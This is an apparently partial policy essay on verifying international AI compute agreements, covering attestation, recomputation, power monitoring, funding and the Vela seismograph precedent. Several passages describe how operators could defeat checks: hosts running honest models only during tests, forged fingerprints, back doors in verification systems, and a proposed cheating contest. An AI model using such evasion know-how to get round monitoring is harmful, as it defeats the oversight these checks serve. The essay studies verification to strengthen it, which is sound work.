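Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps within a few years. They expected verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then. Baker and colleagues, writing the same year, found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but warned that governments could probably get around both the chip-based methods and the external devices until research had advanced substantially. Miles Brundage contributed to both reports, so they are not fully independent.

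| Method | Stage in late 2026 | Main thing missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and inspecting chips | Ready to start | A way to find hidden sites |
| Attestation | On sale for ordinary security | Protection against a government that holds the chips |
| Recomputing inference | Prototype | A secure place to do it |
| Power measurement | Prototype on single chips | Tests on many chips and against adaptable operators |
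| Memory erasure | Early prototype | A faster way to erase disks |
| Network taps that send only hashes | Design, with a pilot of taps under way | A finished device that has survived attack |
| Jointly trusted data centre | Proposal | A design that rival governments accept |

Baker and colleagues also point to methods that rely on people: whistleblower protections, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence work. These need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

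The published costs are mostly targets and rough guesses. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration version of their network device in a few months. Cankaya wants the complete system to cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

Two companies are assembling parts of these systems. Amodo Design is building a pilot that combines network taps with the method of Karvonen and colleagues on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing runs a testbed with racks of servers containing H100s, an earlier Nvidia chip. A government-funded team controls the test plan there, tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes its findings, including failures. These details come from Amodo's own article, which gives no results for either project. Both companies stand to gain if governments adopt AI verification.

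Much of the other evidence also comes from Amodo's equipment. Both power studies used an H200 that the company hosts, so the results do not yet show whether the method works equally well on other chips, let alone on thousands at a time. The Lucid testbed could be more informative because it has many chips and the people trying to beat the system are independent of the company that built it.

Rival governments would also need to agree on what to do when a check fails. A mismatch could result from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what errors it ordinarily makes, and agreeing on a series of steps in which the operator discloses more and more until the cause is clear. Nobody has yet worked out those steps.

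## What could AI verification research give to civilians?

The seismograph network suggests four tests of whether a verification tool could win support from people who have no interest in treaties:

- Shared measurement: the same record serves the inspector and the civilian. A seismologist could use one trace both to study a fault and to check for a nuclear test.
- Open records: people outside the programme can get the data. Anyone could buy copies of the network's films.
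- A waiting question: a large scientific problem needs this kind of data. Wilson had predicted which way the sea floor would slip, and good earthquake records could show whether he was right.
- A paying beneficiary: someone gains enough to pay for the work or lobby for it. Researchers saved the earthquake hazards programme in 1982 partly because several states received its money.

Seismology did poorly on the last of these tests in the 1970s, when the fame of plate tectonics did not secure the network's budget. The tests also come from a single case, so a tool could pass all four and still lose its funding.

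The Defense Department paid for the seismographs, and civilians found uses for them. In AI, commercial development has often come first. Chip makers built security features for business customers, and verification researchers hope to use them. The value of verification research to civilians therefore depends, for each tool, on what it would add to what companies already sell.

### Customers who want the model they paid for

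A customer who sends a question to an AI service cannot see which model answers it. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a design for auditing such services, points out that a provider can save money by secretly running a smaller model or rounding the weights more coarsely.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 cheaply or in countries where the makers do not sell them. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers and examined three closely. Of the 24 model connections they checked, 11 failed an identity test and another three differed substantially from the official model. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through Google and about 37 per cent through the resellers.

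The identity test compared replies to chosen questions with the known response patterns of different models, so it could suggest a substitution but not prove one. Recomputation would give stronger evidence, but it needs the weights, which customers of closed models don't have. Google or OpenAI could run the check for their own models, and they have a reason to because fakes damage their reputations.

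Honest services also make mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and kept the model from choosing its most likely tokens, so some replies to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. Customers can already look for such faults in open-weight models, which anyone can download. They ask the service to pick the most likely token every time, then compare the reply with one from a trusted copy of the model. Karvonen and colleagues tried this in a small study of companies that host Llama 3.1 8B.

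Moonshot AI, which makes the open-weight Kimi models, chose a different method after users complained about versions hosted by other companies. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* presents a public tool that gives each host a set of standard tests and compares the scores with Moonshot's own. A full run takes about 15 hours on 16 chips. Many of the bad results came from wrong settings, which the tests detect well. But a dishonest host could recognise the tests and run the proper model only while they lasted, so no arms inspector could accept this check, though it may satisfy customers.

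Billing is another possible use. AI services charge by the token, sometimes including reasoning tokens that the customer never sees. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) proposes tying each charge to proof of the run that produced it. An inspector measuring how much computing an operator has done needs a similar tally.

### Finding broken chips

Chips sometimes give wrong answers without any error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from Meta that hardware failed about every 2.78 hours in training on 16,000 chips, and that about 1.4 per cent of the failures were silent data corruption. That is roughly one every eight days. A single bad chip can spoil a model's training, and engineers may spend weeks looking for a software bug that doesn't exist.

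The usual stress tests are not good at finding these chips. At ByteDance, the Chinese company where Zheng and several colleagues worked, they missed more than 60 per cent of the defective ones, because some faults appear only with particular data. ByteDance now repeats the actual training work:

1. It divides the cluster into two groups and gives both the same data.
2. It compares hashes of their results at a few points in the calculation, which slows the work by about 3 per cent.
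3. When the hashes differ, it removes the suspect machines and restarts the training.
4. It then repeats the faulty step on the suspect machines and on healthy ones, comparing every intermediate result until it finds the chip.

The system had dealt with 40 incidents by the time Zheng and colleagues wrote. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a similar system at Google, which immediately repeated any step in the models' training that looked suspicious. It repeated about 0.25 per cent of steps, and 6 per cent of those repeats revealed a real hardware fault, or about 15 faults in every 100,000 steps.

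ByteDance thus regularly uses recomputation in commercial training, where the verification experiments had left the most doubt. The comparison works only if healthy chips give exactly the same result, so ByteDance fixed the random numbers and the order of the additions. This changed the time per step by no more than 0.01 per cent. It is therefore practical for a company that controls all its own machines to repeat a large training run exactly. A verifier with different chips, or without the operator's software, would find it harder.

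Inspectors could also use the fault records. Zheng and colleagues found that some defective chips repeated their error on every replay, while others repeated it only about once in 100 million replays. So an honest operator could fail a check and then pass every rerun. Without statistics on how often this happens, an inspector could not tell whether a mismatch was suspicious.

But companies can save money when checking for broken chips because they don't need to guard against deliberate deception. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeats only the calculations that determine which other words a model attends to as it processes each word, because errors there do lasting damage that is hard to notice. It uses lighter checks for everything else. On two small models, this added between 1.65 and 6.76 per cent to the running time. But the short fingerprints it compares are designed to catch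 accidental errors, and a cheat could probably construct a false result with the right fingerprint. Companies have little reason to pay for protection against that.

### Private data on someone else's computer

Hospitals and businesses would like to use powerful models without letting the provider read their data. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but the model normally has to work on a readable copy in the computer's memory. Confidential computing blocks access to that memory, even by the machine's owner, and attestation lets the customer check that this protection is in place before sending any data.

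Companies already sell confidential computing. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has added it to a product for businesses. Cohere also plans to publish the software that runs the models, so that independent auditors can confirm that it does not record or export customers' data. Three generations of NVIDIA chips support confidential computing, according to the company's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

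Medical researchers have found uses too. *Secure phasing of private genomes in a trusted execution environment with TX-Phase* describes a way to analyse people's genomes inside a sealed area of an Intel processor. Security researchers have found flaws in the technology, though Intel has patched most of them. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review of their medical uses, says these areas could remove a regulatory barrier to running language models on patient data in the cloud.

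Attestation also has competitors. In a hospital trial on respiratory infections in young children, several computers jointly processed encrypted patient data, so the method did not depend on trusting one chip. *Clinical research on secure multi-party computation technology for auxiliary respiratory pathogen diagnosis* reports that accuracy differed by only 0.5 per cent from the unencrypted version. Each result took 2.3 seconds instead of 0.15, which was fast enough for non-urgent diagnosis. *Safeguarding biomedical AI* reviews another kind of encrypted computing that lets institutions study genomes together without exchanging the raw data. Hospitals could get much of the privacy they want from methods like these, but using them would not advance AI verification.

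A hospital and an inspector can use the same attestation, but the hospital mainly worries about hackers and curious employees at the cloud company, while the inspector has to worry about a government that can take the chips apart in its own laboratory. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) argues that protecting AI systems from attacks by states will probably take years of research, and that companies may fail to coordinate on it. Verification research could contribute most to this kind of protection, because chips that could withstand a hostile government would also protect a hospital.

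### Testing a model without seeing its weights

Auditors and scientists want to test closed models, but the companies want to keep the weights secret. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a compromise. As the model answers, the provider saves the numbers passing between blocks of the model's layers, along with their hashes. The client then picks a block, and a sealed computer repeats that block's calculation and compares the results. If the provider had used another model or made up the answer, the numbers would not match.

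A scientist could use this to publish an experiment on a closed model along with evidence of which model produced the results. An inspector needs the same evidence to confirm that the model in use is the one that passed its tests. So far this is a research design, not a service, and it is unclear who would pay for it. Scientists have little money, and a company gains little by opening itself to examination unless customers or the law require it.

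Some researchers hope to check an AI's work without seeing the private data behind it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that uses medical records to judge whether an employee is fit for work. The employer should be able to check the conclusion without reading the records. Ideally, the check would also be much quicker than redoing the work. But earlier research has shown limits on such quick checks when the calculation depends on querying an outside source, even if nothing has to stay private.

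### Software proofs and power records

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or chip design meets its specification. Both sides of an AI agreement would want such proofs for the software in a network tap or a jointly guarded computer. Banks, hospitals and power companies also want them, as protection against hackers.

Civilian demand can redirect this work, as it did with *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million British government programme run by ARIA. The programme originally planned to demonstrate AI with safety guarantees in areas such as electricity grids and supply chains. In 2026 it dropped a planned round of those projects and moved its demonstrations to cybersecurity. ARIA explained that AI had advanced faster than expected and that it could no longer assume high-risk AI would be kept from open release. The new tools may still help with AI verification, especially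 as ARIA intends to make them open source. But a verification programme that depended on civilian support might also have to change direction to meet more urgent civilian needs.

Power records look less promising. An electricity company has to know how much power a data centre will draw and how sharply that demand will swing, which it can learn from a meter at the site's connection to the grid. Researchers who detect hidden training measure the current to individual chips many times a second, and that detail would add little to the company's forecasts. The two uses overlap mainly in the site's total power use, which utilities already meter. Those totals could help a planner estimate demand and an inspector estimate how much computing took place.

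### A science of how AI behaves

The largest open question on the list is why AI models behave as they do. Kraprayoon writes that as models grow, they develop abilities researchers cannot predict, and that the market will probably pay for too little of the basic research needed to understand this. Large open records of what models and agents do, including their failures, could help.

Existing records of AI incidents are patchy. Public databases rely on news articles, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). The paper suggests that countries first agree on what counts as an incident, so that their national records can be compared. Seismology was in a similar state before the network, when observatories kept their own records and used many kinds of instruments.

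Of the 187 papers whose code used unofficial resellers, 116 had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. If a reseller supplied the wrong model, the results may describe a model that the paper never names. When Zhang and colleagues tested for harmful replies, the scores they got through resellers ranged from somewhat below the official model's to nearly twice as high. Proof of which model answered would let an outsider interpret such an experiment years later, as the calibration pulse did for a seismogram.

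But AI verification would not produce these records by itself. Its designers want inspectors to receive only hashes and verdicts, while the operator keeps the contents. A scientist who studies how agents go wrong has to read what the agents did, so the scientist could use the inspector's proof of the model's identity but little else.

### Would a product market keep the researchers?

Most current demand is for products: sealed computing, reliable chips, honest billing and secure software. Seismology had products too, such as oil surveys, but the discovery of plate tectonics helped give Sykes a university career from which to challenge official claims about Soviet tests.

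Products bring in money sooner, but the companies that build them compete with verification projects for staff. OpenAI's job advertisement *Software Engineer, Private Computing* offers $230,000 to $385,000 a year to engineers who build products with confidential computing and sealed processors. AI verification needs some of the same skills, and the pay is two to three times or more what nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn.

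Engineers who take such jobs keep their skills, so a government could try to hire them later. Companies can also let their staff work on verification in the meantime. Karvonen and colleagues, one of whom was at Anthropic, developed their method this way. But these engineers would work for the companies whose claims an inspector has to check. An OpenAI engineer who publicly doubted the company's account of its computing would be in a much weaker position than Sykes was at Columbia.

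Companies also have little reason to solve the hardest problems. Kraprayoon expects them to fix the failures that customers notice or that could get them sued. ByteDance needs to find faulty chips, but it doesn't need to prove to the US government that it has hidden nothing. A product market would probably preserve the skills but draw many of the best people away from verification.

### The signal travels with the secret

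Every use of these records described so far depends on operators letting someone see evidence of their work. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, explains why they may refuse. Daley imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare in advance every training run above a certain size. A joint technical body would compare reports of chip use with inventories and other evidence.

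To judge whether a run stayed below the limit, that body might need to know how many chips a site has, how they connect, how busy they are and what they are running. The same facts would show how quickly a country could mobilise its computers, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do military work and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. Daley takes this argument from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side can expose the other's weaknesses.

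The problem is worst where forbidden and permitted work happen in the same place. A missile silo is large and fixed and has one purpose, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A data centre is large and fixed like a silo, but it can do many kinds of work, as a fermenter can.

Better technology can reduce the need for inspectors on site, but it can also extract more secrets from the same data. A series of attestations might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could combine these data with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers, and could store them until it had better AI to analyse them. A government deciding what to disclose therefore has to consider what others might learn from it years later.

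Daley thinks these problems reinforce each other. Fear of spying makes a government release less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which require more access and so increase the fear of spying. In the test-ban debate, opponents could assume the best conditions for hiding an explosion in a cavity and treat any remaining chance of cheating as unacceptable. A better monitoring tool can therefore make an agreement harder to reach if it is also more useful for spying.

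Opening the records to civilians would make this worse, because a rival could read whatever a scientist could. This is the biggest difference from seismology. Nobody owns an earthquake, and publishing its trace reveals no one's secrets. A Soviet nuclear test did have an owner, but its seismic waves crossed the border without permission. Computing work can have several owners at once, and any of them may object to disclosure. The developer owns the weights, customers own their questions, and a government may want to hide the work's purpose. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, acknowledges that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may obstruct verification before technical limits do.

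Open-weight models and chip faults are the closest equivalents in AI to earthquakes. Anyone can recompute an open model's answers, at least when the questions are not private. ByteDance's researchers were able to publish when their defective chips began to fail, without revealing a model or a customer's data. About a quarter of the faults appeared before the chips entered service, and 40 per cent appeared around a year afterwards.

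### Can verification reveal less?

Daley proposes a design requirement called "filterability". A monitoring system should separate the compliance result from everything else it could reveal, and let the inspected side check what it collected, kept and passed on. Daley mentions a method that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but considers it unproven that a whole system could do this against a hostile government. Even a perfectly filtered system could not stop intelligence agencies from drawing conclusions from other sources.

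Companies are already trying something similar with their customers. On 19 August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a way to look for misuse across many requests without keeping customers' data. An automated system reviews the requests, and the customer controls the encrypted storage. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity unless the customer chooses to share more. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic instead required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

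A short alert is easy to keep private until someone disputes it. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open problems. Somebody may have to look at the data to settle an appeal. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) suggests keeping data sealed in such cases unless the system first makes a record, which the user can inspect, of exactly what is leaving, who will receive it and why. This would give customers part of what Daley wants for governments. A customer who dislikes the record can change providers, but that would not help a government that learns from the record that its secrets have already been disclosed.

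Bucknall and colleagues answer differently because they ask what rivals could safely research together, rather than what they could let each other monitor. They consider four dangers: joint work could advance dangerous AI in general, help the rival more, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm. They judge that rivals could work together more easily on verification methods and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure or tests of AI models. A method for proving how much computing a training run used probably would not help anyone build a better model, because it only confirms a claim the developer has already made.

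One precedent dates from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Another is the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner in joint research could hide a back door in a verification system and later use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing the system in the open and paying large rewards to people who find flaws. Open development doesn't resolve Daley's worry about the data from a working system. Seismologists shared their records, but AI researchers may have to settle for sharing their tools, test results and failures.

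### Which uses look most promising?

The ranking below is a judgement about which civilian uses would most support AI verification research, based mainly on present use and on how closely the civilian's needs match the inspector's.

| Rank | Candidate | Shared measurement | Open records | Waiting question | Paying beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recomputation | Strong | For open-weight models and some chip faults | Small | AI companies and their customers |
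| 2 | Attestation | Strong, but against weaker attackers | No | None | Businesses and hospitals |
| 3 | Formally verified software and hardware | Partial | If the designs are open | Small | Governments and buyers of secure systems |
| 4 | Private testing of closed models | Strong | Results, but not weights | Large | Few so far |
| 5 | Open behaviour records | Mostly the model's identity | If the owners agree | Largest | Few so far |
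| 6 | Power and workload records | Mostly site totals | Unlikely | None | Utilities, which already have meters |

Recomputation ranks first because companies already use it on training runs and outsiders can use it on open-weight models without permission, although attestation probably has the larger market. Formal verification is useful, but it would attract money even if nobody signed an AI agreement, so it is a poor reason to fund AI verification. If scientific promise were all that mattered, behaviour records and private testing would come first.

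None of the candidates resembles plate tectonics yet. Behaviour records come closest because they bear on a large question that interests people far outside arms control. But Wilson's theory made a prediction that a few good earthquake records could test, and researchers would need similarly precise predictions about AI before a collection of behaviour records could settle much.

Scientists would also need access to models that companies now keep closed. Private testing might provide it, if companies let scientists run experiments on those models and publish the results with proof of which model produced them. Verification research would then supply something AI science needs and companies have little reason to build on their own.

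## What would a public programme for AI verification need?

A public programme would have to create most of the field it funded. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Tom Milton estimated in August 2026 that only about 15 full-time engineers in the world were working on the technology, in fewer than a dozen projects. Milton runs Amodo Design and admits that his argument serves its interests, but the field is so small that he probably knows most of the other people in it. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, write that barely 50 people work on AI verification, and they call that optimistic. Their number probably includes people who are not engineers.

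### Who pays now?

Milton thinks the world has spent less than £15 million (about $20 million) on technical research into verifying international AI agreements, and perhaps as little as £5 million. In 1959 the Berkner panel asked for $18 million a year for seismology, which is nearly $200 million in 2024 prices. So AI verification has received, in total, at most about a tenth of what the panel wanted for a single year.

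Some newer money goes to closely related work. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant from the philanthropy Coefficient Giving for a public tracker of data centres, which could help inspectors find undeclared sites. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) reports that Lucid, the company with the adversarial testbed, raised money from investors to sell proof of where an AI model runs. Lucid's fifteen people will presumably do much of their work for business customers.

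General AI safety research has far more money, but most of it pays for studying how models behave. The Institute for Progress (IFP), the Washington think tank where Fist and Khan work, gave a rough figure for the whole field in 2025, shown below.

| Money | Amount | For verification? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technical research on verifying AI agreements, up to August 2026 | Under £15 million | Yes | Milton |
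| Data-centre tracker, March 2026 | $2.74 million | Partly | Epoch AI |
| Investment in Lucid, November 2026 | $13 million | Partly | Nexithon Technologies |
| General support for Epoch AI, October 2026 | $22.7 million | No | Epoch AI |
| AI safety research, per year | Roughly $100 million | No | IFP |

Government spending is harder to trace. The clearest example is the government-funded team that tries to defeat the methods on Lucid's testbed. Milton wants Britain's AI Security Institute to review Amodo's pilot, and says this could produce the first public paper on such systems with a government collaborator. Milton also says OpenAI and Anthropic have both expressed interest in verification, but gives no figure for what either spends on it.

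### The request of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). The signers warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve too fast for people to understand or control. They wrote that society might need more time, but that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support work with other countries on the "technical and governance tools" that would let the world control how fast automated AI research advances.

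The letter had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote about it the next day, and 1,324 on 2 August (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it. In an early tally, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

The signers wanted preparations for a possible slowdown but did not ask for one to begin. They named no agency, budget or deadline. "Tools" could mean laws and institutions as easily as network taps, so a government could grant the request without funding any verification research.

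The White House does not seem to have replied formally. *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked with officials there about building such tools and wanted the government to control them. In mid-September, two days after Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk called on the industry to slow down, President Trump rejected the idea on the grounds that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

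Trump was answering a request to slow AI down. A president can refuse that request and still fund ways to check a future agreement. Kennedy's government funded Vela while it continued to test nuclear weapons underground.

### What would Congress pay for?

The bills that Fist and colleagues discuss mostly impose duties rather than fund research. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that can speed up or automate AI research, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report dangers. These laws could help verifiers indirectly. For example, an employee might report a hidden training run that no instrument had detected.

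The Chip Security Act comes closer to AI verification. It would require a way to confirm where AI chips are without exposing private data, mainly to stop smuggling. IFP supports it in the full report behind the 23 recommendations. If it passed, chip makers would presumably have to develop a tool that treaty inspectors also want, and chip buyers would pay for it.

A bill in Congress by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan uses "verification" in another sense, to mean independent testing of powerful AI models. The testers would report to the government at least twice a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. Their reports would reveal little about how a foreign data centre was using its chips.

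In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) described Congress as divided and thought major AI safety legislation was unlikely before a serious incident. But research funding may not require a major law. Kraprayoon suggested in 2025 that agencies could move 5 to 10 per cent of their existing AI research funds into assurance and security, a field broader than verification that includes protecting AI hardware from hostile states.

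### Proposals that cite Vela

Fist and colleagues want DARPA, as ARPA is now called, to pay for complete working prototypes, and the National Science Foundation to pay for the underlying science. They cite Vela as the precedent for the DARPA programme. They want to copy its use of a defence agency to fund urgent work that is too far from the market for companies to do alone.

They describe Vela as a project to verify Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty, but it began four years earlier, and its seismic research dealt with underground tests, which the treaty left legal. The actual history supports their argument better, because ARPA paid for the research before anyone knew whether there would be an agreement to verify.

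They also propose a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy, co-led by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The consortium would set goals, award grants, run prize competitions and build a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could check. For a sense of scale, IFP quotes RAND's cost estimates for a different kind of data centre, one that protects AI models from theft. RAND put a proof of concept at $37 million to $50 million and a full-size version at $277 million to $345 million.

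The most original part of the plan is a contest in cheating:

1. Each team gets a small cluster of AI chips and runs real work on it.
2. The teams make mock agreements about how they may use their chips, and build equipment to check one another.
3. Judges award prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught, and for proving that someone else broke one.

Seismologists learned much from explosions like Gnome and Long Shot because they knew when and where each one had happened. The contest would give AI researchers similar knowledge, since the organisers could find out afterwards who had cheated and count the violations the equipment had missed.

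Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* is inspired by Vela and by the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet teams each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Milton wants Britain to host joint AI experiments with companies and other governments, and to plan international ones for 2027. In 1988 and 1990, before a treaty was in place, Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to learn whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets.

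None of these proposals includes much about the part of Vela that helped earth scientists most: a standard instrument in many places, with records open to everyone. Taylor (2026), who established CAISI and now runs an AI company, comes closest in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* by calling for public, standardised testing tools. But those tools would test AI models, not check how an operator uses its computers.

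### Four choices to copy, and what they cost

Outside scientists guided the design of the seismographs and chose proven instruments that also suited civilian research. An AI verification programme could give this job to a National Academies committee with members from universities, chip makers and arms control. It would decide what the shared equipment must measure, how accurately, and which reference tests every set must pass.

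CAISI is the obvious alternative, and Fist and colleagues want Congress to give it at least $84 million a year for all its work. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the centre, since renamed, answered informally to a White House office. Foreign governments might therefore see its specification as White House policy.

An outside committee would take longer, and it would have conflicts of interest too. Many of the people who know most about AI data centres work for the companies that inspectors would check, or for firms like Amodo that could win the contracts. The Berkner panel had a similar problem, because its seismologists recommended money for seismology.

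Scientists also cannot settle how much undetected cheating a government should accept. Daley points out that neither side in the 1963 test-ban talks got its number of inspections from a technical expert. A committee for AI should estimate how much hidden computing each verification design would miss, and let governments decide whether that is acceptable.

The next feature to copy is a cheap shared instrument. The open network used only about 5 per cent of Vela's seismic money, while the Air Force kept its own monitoring system. The AI equivalent might be identical racks of chips, fitted with current sensors and network taps, at a dozen universities. Every rack would run the same reference jobs, so that researchers could compare their results as seismologists compared calibrated traces. Fist and colleagues say a modern rack costs more than $3 million, so twelve with their sensors might cost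 $40 million. Intelligence agencies would meanwhile use satellites, informants and chip-sales records to search for hidden data centres, as IFP recommends.

The drawback of open equipment is that a cheat could study it and practise against it. Daley would publish some of the tests and give more sensitive ones to a panel that both sides trust. The panel would keep its methods secret but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they were.

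The programme should also distribute its records from the start, as the network did. The racks could run open-weight models on public data, so the recordings would contain no secrets. An archive could hold power traces, rounding differences between chips, hardware faults, and attempts to cheat, including successful ones. Even a small archive would help, because the power studies have so far relied on a machine at Amodo. Fist and colleagues do not include an archive among their consortium's tasks. The archive would need permanent staff, and some recordings might help people evade detection. It would also contain little about the largest training runs, because companies would rarely contribute recordings of them.

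Finally, the founders should decide who will pay for upkeep before the first sponsor leaves. ARPA stopped paying for the seismographs before Congress had agreed on a replacement budget. For AI, the founding agreement could name the next agency, the date it takes over and the line in its budget. The seismographs cost less than $1 million a year to run, or roughly 5 per cent of total spending on the network by 1967. AI hardware goes out of date much faster. If the $40 million of racks needed replacing every four years, that alone would cost $10 million a year. A guaranteed budget could also keep useless equipment running, so the agreement should set a date for deciding whether to shut down the racks.

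### Would the seismic model work for AI?

The first seismograph stations opened two and a half years after the Berkner panel's full recommendations, and the network was essentially complete six years later. Fist and colleagues cite estimates that AI capabilities double every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. If an AI verification programme followed the same schedule, capabilities would double more than four times before its first instrument was running and about 15 times before it was finished, even at the slower rate.

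The programme could move faster than the seismograph network did. A dozen racks are much easier to install than 120 seismograph stations, and researchers could start work before the last rack is in place. Sykes's test of transform faults included earthquakes from more than five years before the network was complete.

A seismograph from 1961 was still useful in 1990 because the Earth had hardly changed, but a method that detects training on today's chips may fail on the next generation. A public programme would therefore do better to standardise the reference jobs and the format of the records, and to expect the hardware to change. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing ideas that negotiators later built into the 1996 test-ban treaty. Daley would copy its joint testing, but in short cycles that the participants can revise.

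Inspectors may also need to change what they measure. A limit on computing makes sense only if computing is a fair guide to a model's abilities. Better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computing, and some models gain new abilities by doing more computing when they answer a question. Timing also matters more than it did for a test ban. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after the operator has finished and copied the model, they are too late to stop it.

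Private ownership is a harder problem. ARPA could buy the seismographs it wanted, but the largest AI clusters belong to companies and contain their secrets. The seismograph hosts are a partial precedent, because they supplied sites and staff in return for instruments and training. Kraprayoon proposes a similar bargain for AI security research. Companies would provide access to their models and computers. In return they would get government-funded researchers to work on their problems, early access to results and the right to sell what came out of the work. But an observatory risked little by joining the network, whereas an AI company might be helping to create limits on its own business. It could withdraw if the research began to threaten its plans.

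Researchers would also learn nothing about a Chinese data centre from racks in American universities. They could only use the racks to learn how to check other people's computers, whereas the seismograph network could record Soviet explosions even though the Soviet Union had refused to join. An AI programme would therefore need joint experiments with foreign governments much earlier than Vela did.

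### Fund the mission or rely on civilian uses?

The best argument for funding the mission directly is that companies have little reason to build equipment that could withstand a hostile government. IFP considers most of the promising technologies too far from commercial use for industry to develop alone. A sponsor with a clear mission can also pay for work with no other use, such as finding out whether a rival could disguise a training run. Vela is the obvious example of this approach succeeding, and Jih credits the Defense Department with developing the technical basis for all American test-ban negotiations since the programme began.

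Justifying a programme by its civilian uses can also divert it from its purpose. A verification programme that turned to cybersecurity, as Britain's Safeguarded AI did, might produce excellent security products but no way to check compliance with an agreement. The field has so few engineers that losing even five to other work would be a serious setback.

The case for relying on civilian uses is that governments lose interest. ARPA's seismic budget lost 86 per cent of its value during the 1970s, even while diplomats were negotiating. An administration that did not want an AI agreement could easily cut a programme whose only purpose was to check compliance with one. Lucid's investors backed it without waiting for a treaty, because the company expects customers and regulators to demand proof instead of promises. If many businesses buy products that provide such proof, data centres will already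 have some of the necessary chips and sensors when governments need them, and technicians will know how to run them.

For now, the argument for funding the mission is stronger, because AI verification most lacks the work that customers will not pay for. A public programme should pay for the shared racks, the archive and the teams that try to defeat the equipment. It can leave most location checks and private computing to the market. It should also support some researchers in universities, where they would have other work if the programme ended and could criticise it more freely. Kraprayoon's proposed fellowship and small-grants scheme would do this for AI security in general for about $40 million a year. A pilot of the fellowship would cost $5 million to $10 million.

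A modest verification programme might spend $10 million a year on hardware, $20 million on 50 researchers at $400,000 each including overheads, and $5 million on records and joint experiments. The total, roughly $35 million, is about 11 per cent of the Energy Department's budget for detecting nuclear explosions. Hiring could be harder than finding the money, because leading AI developers pay senior engineers at least $500,000.
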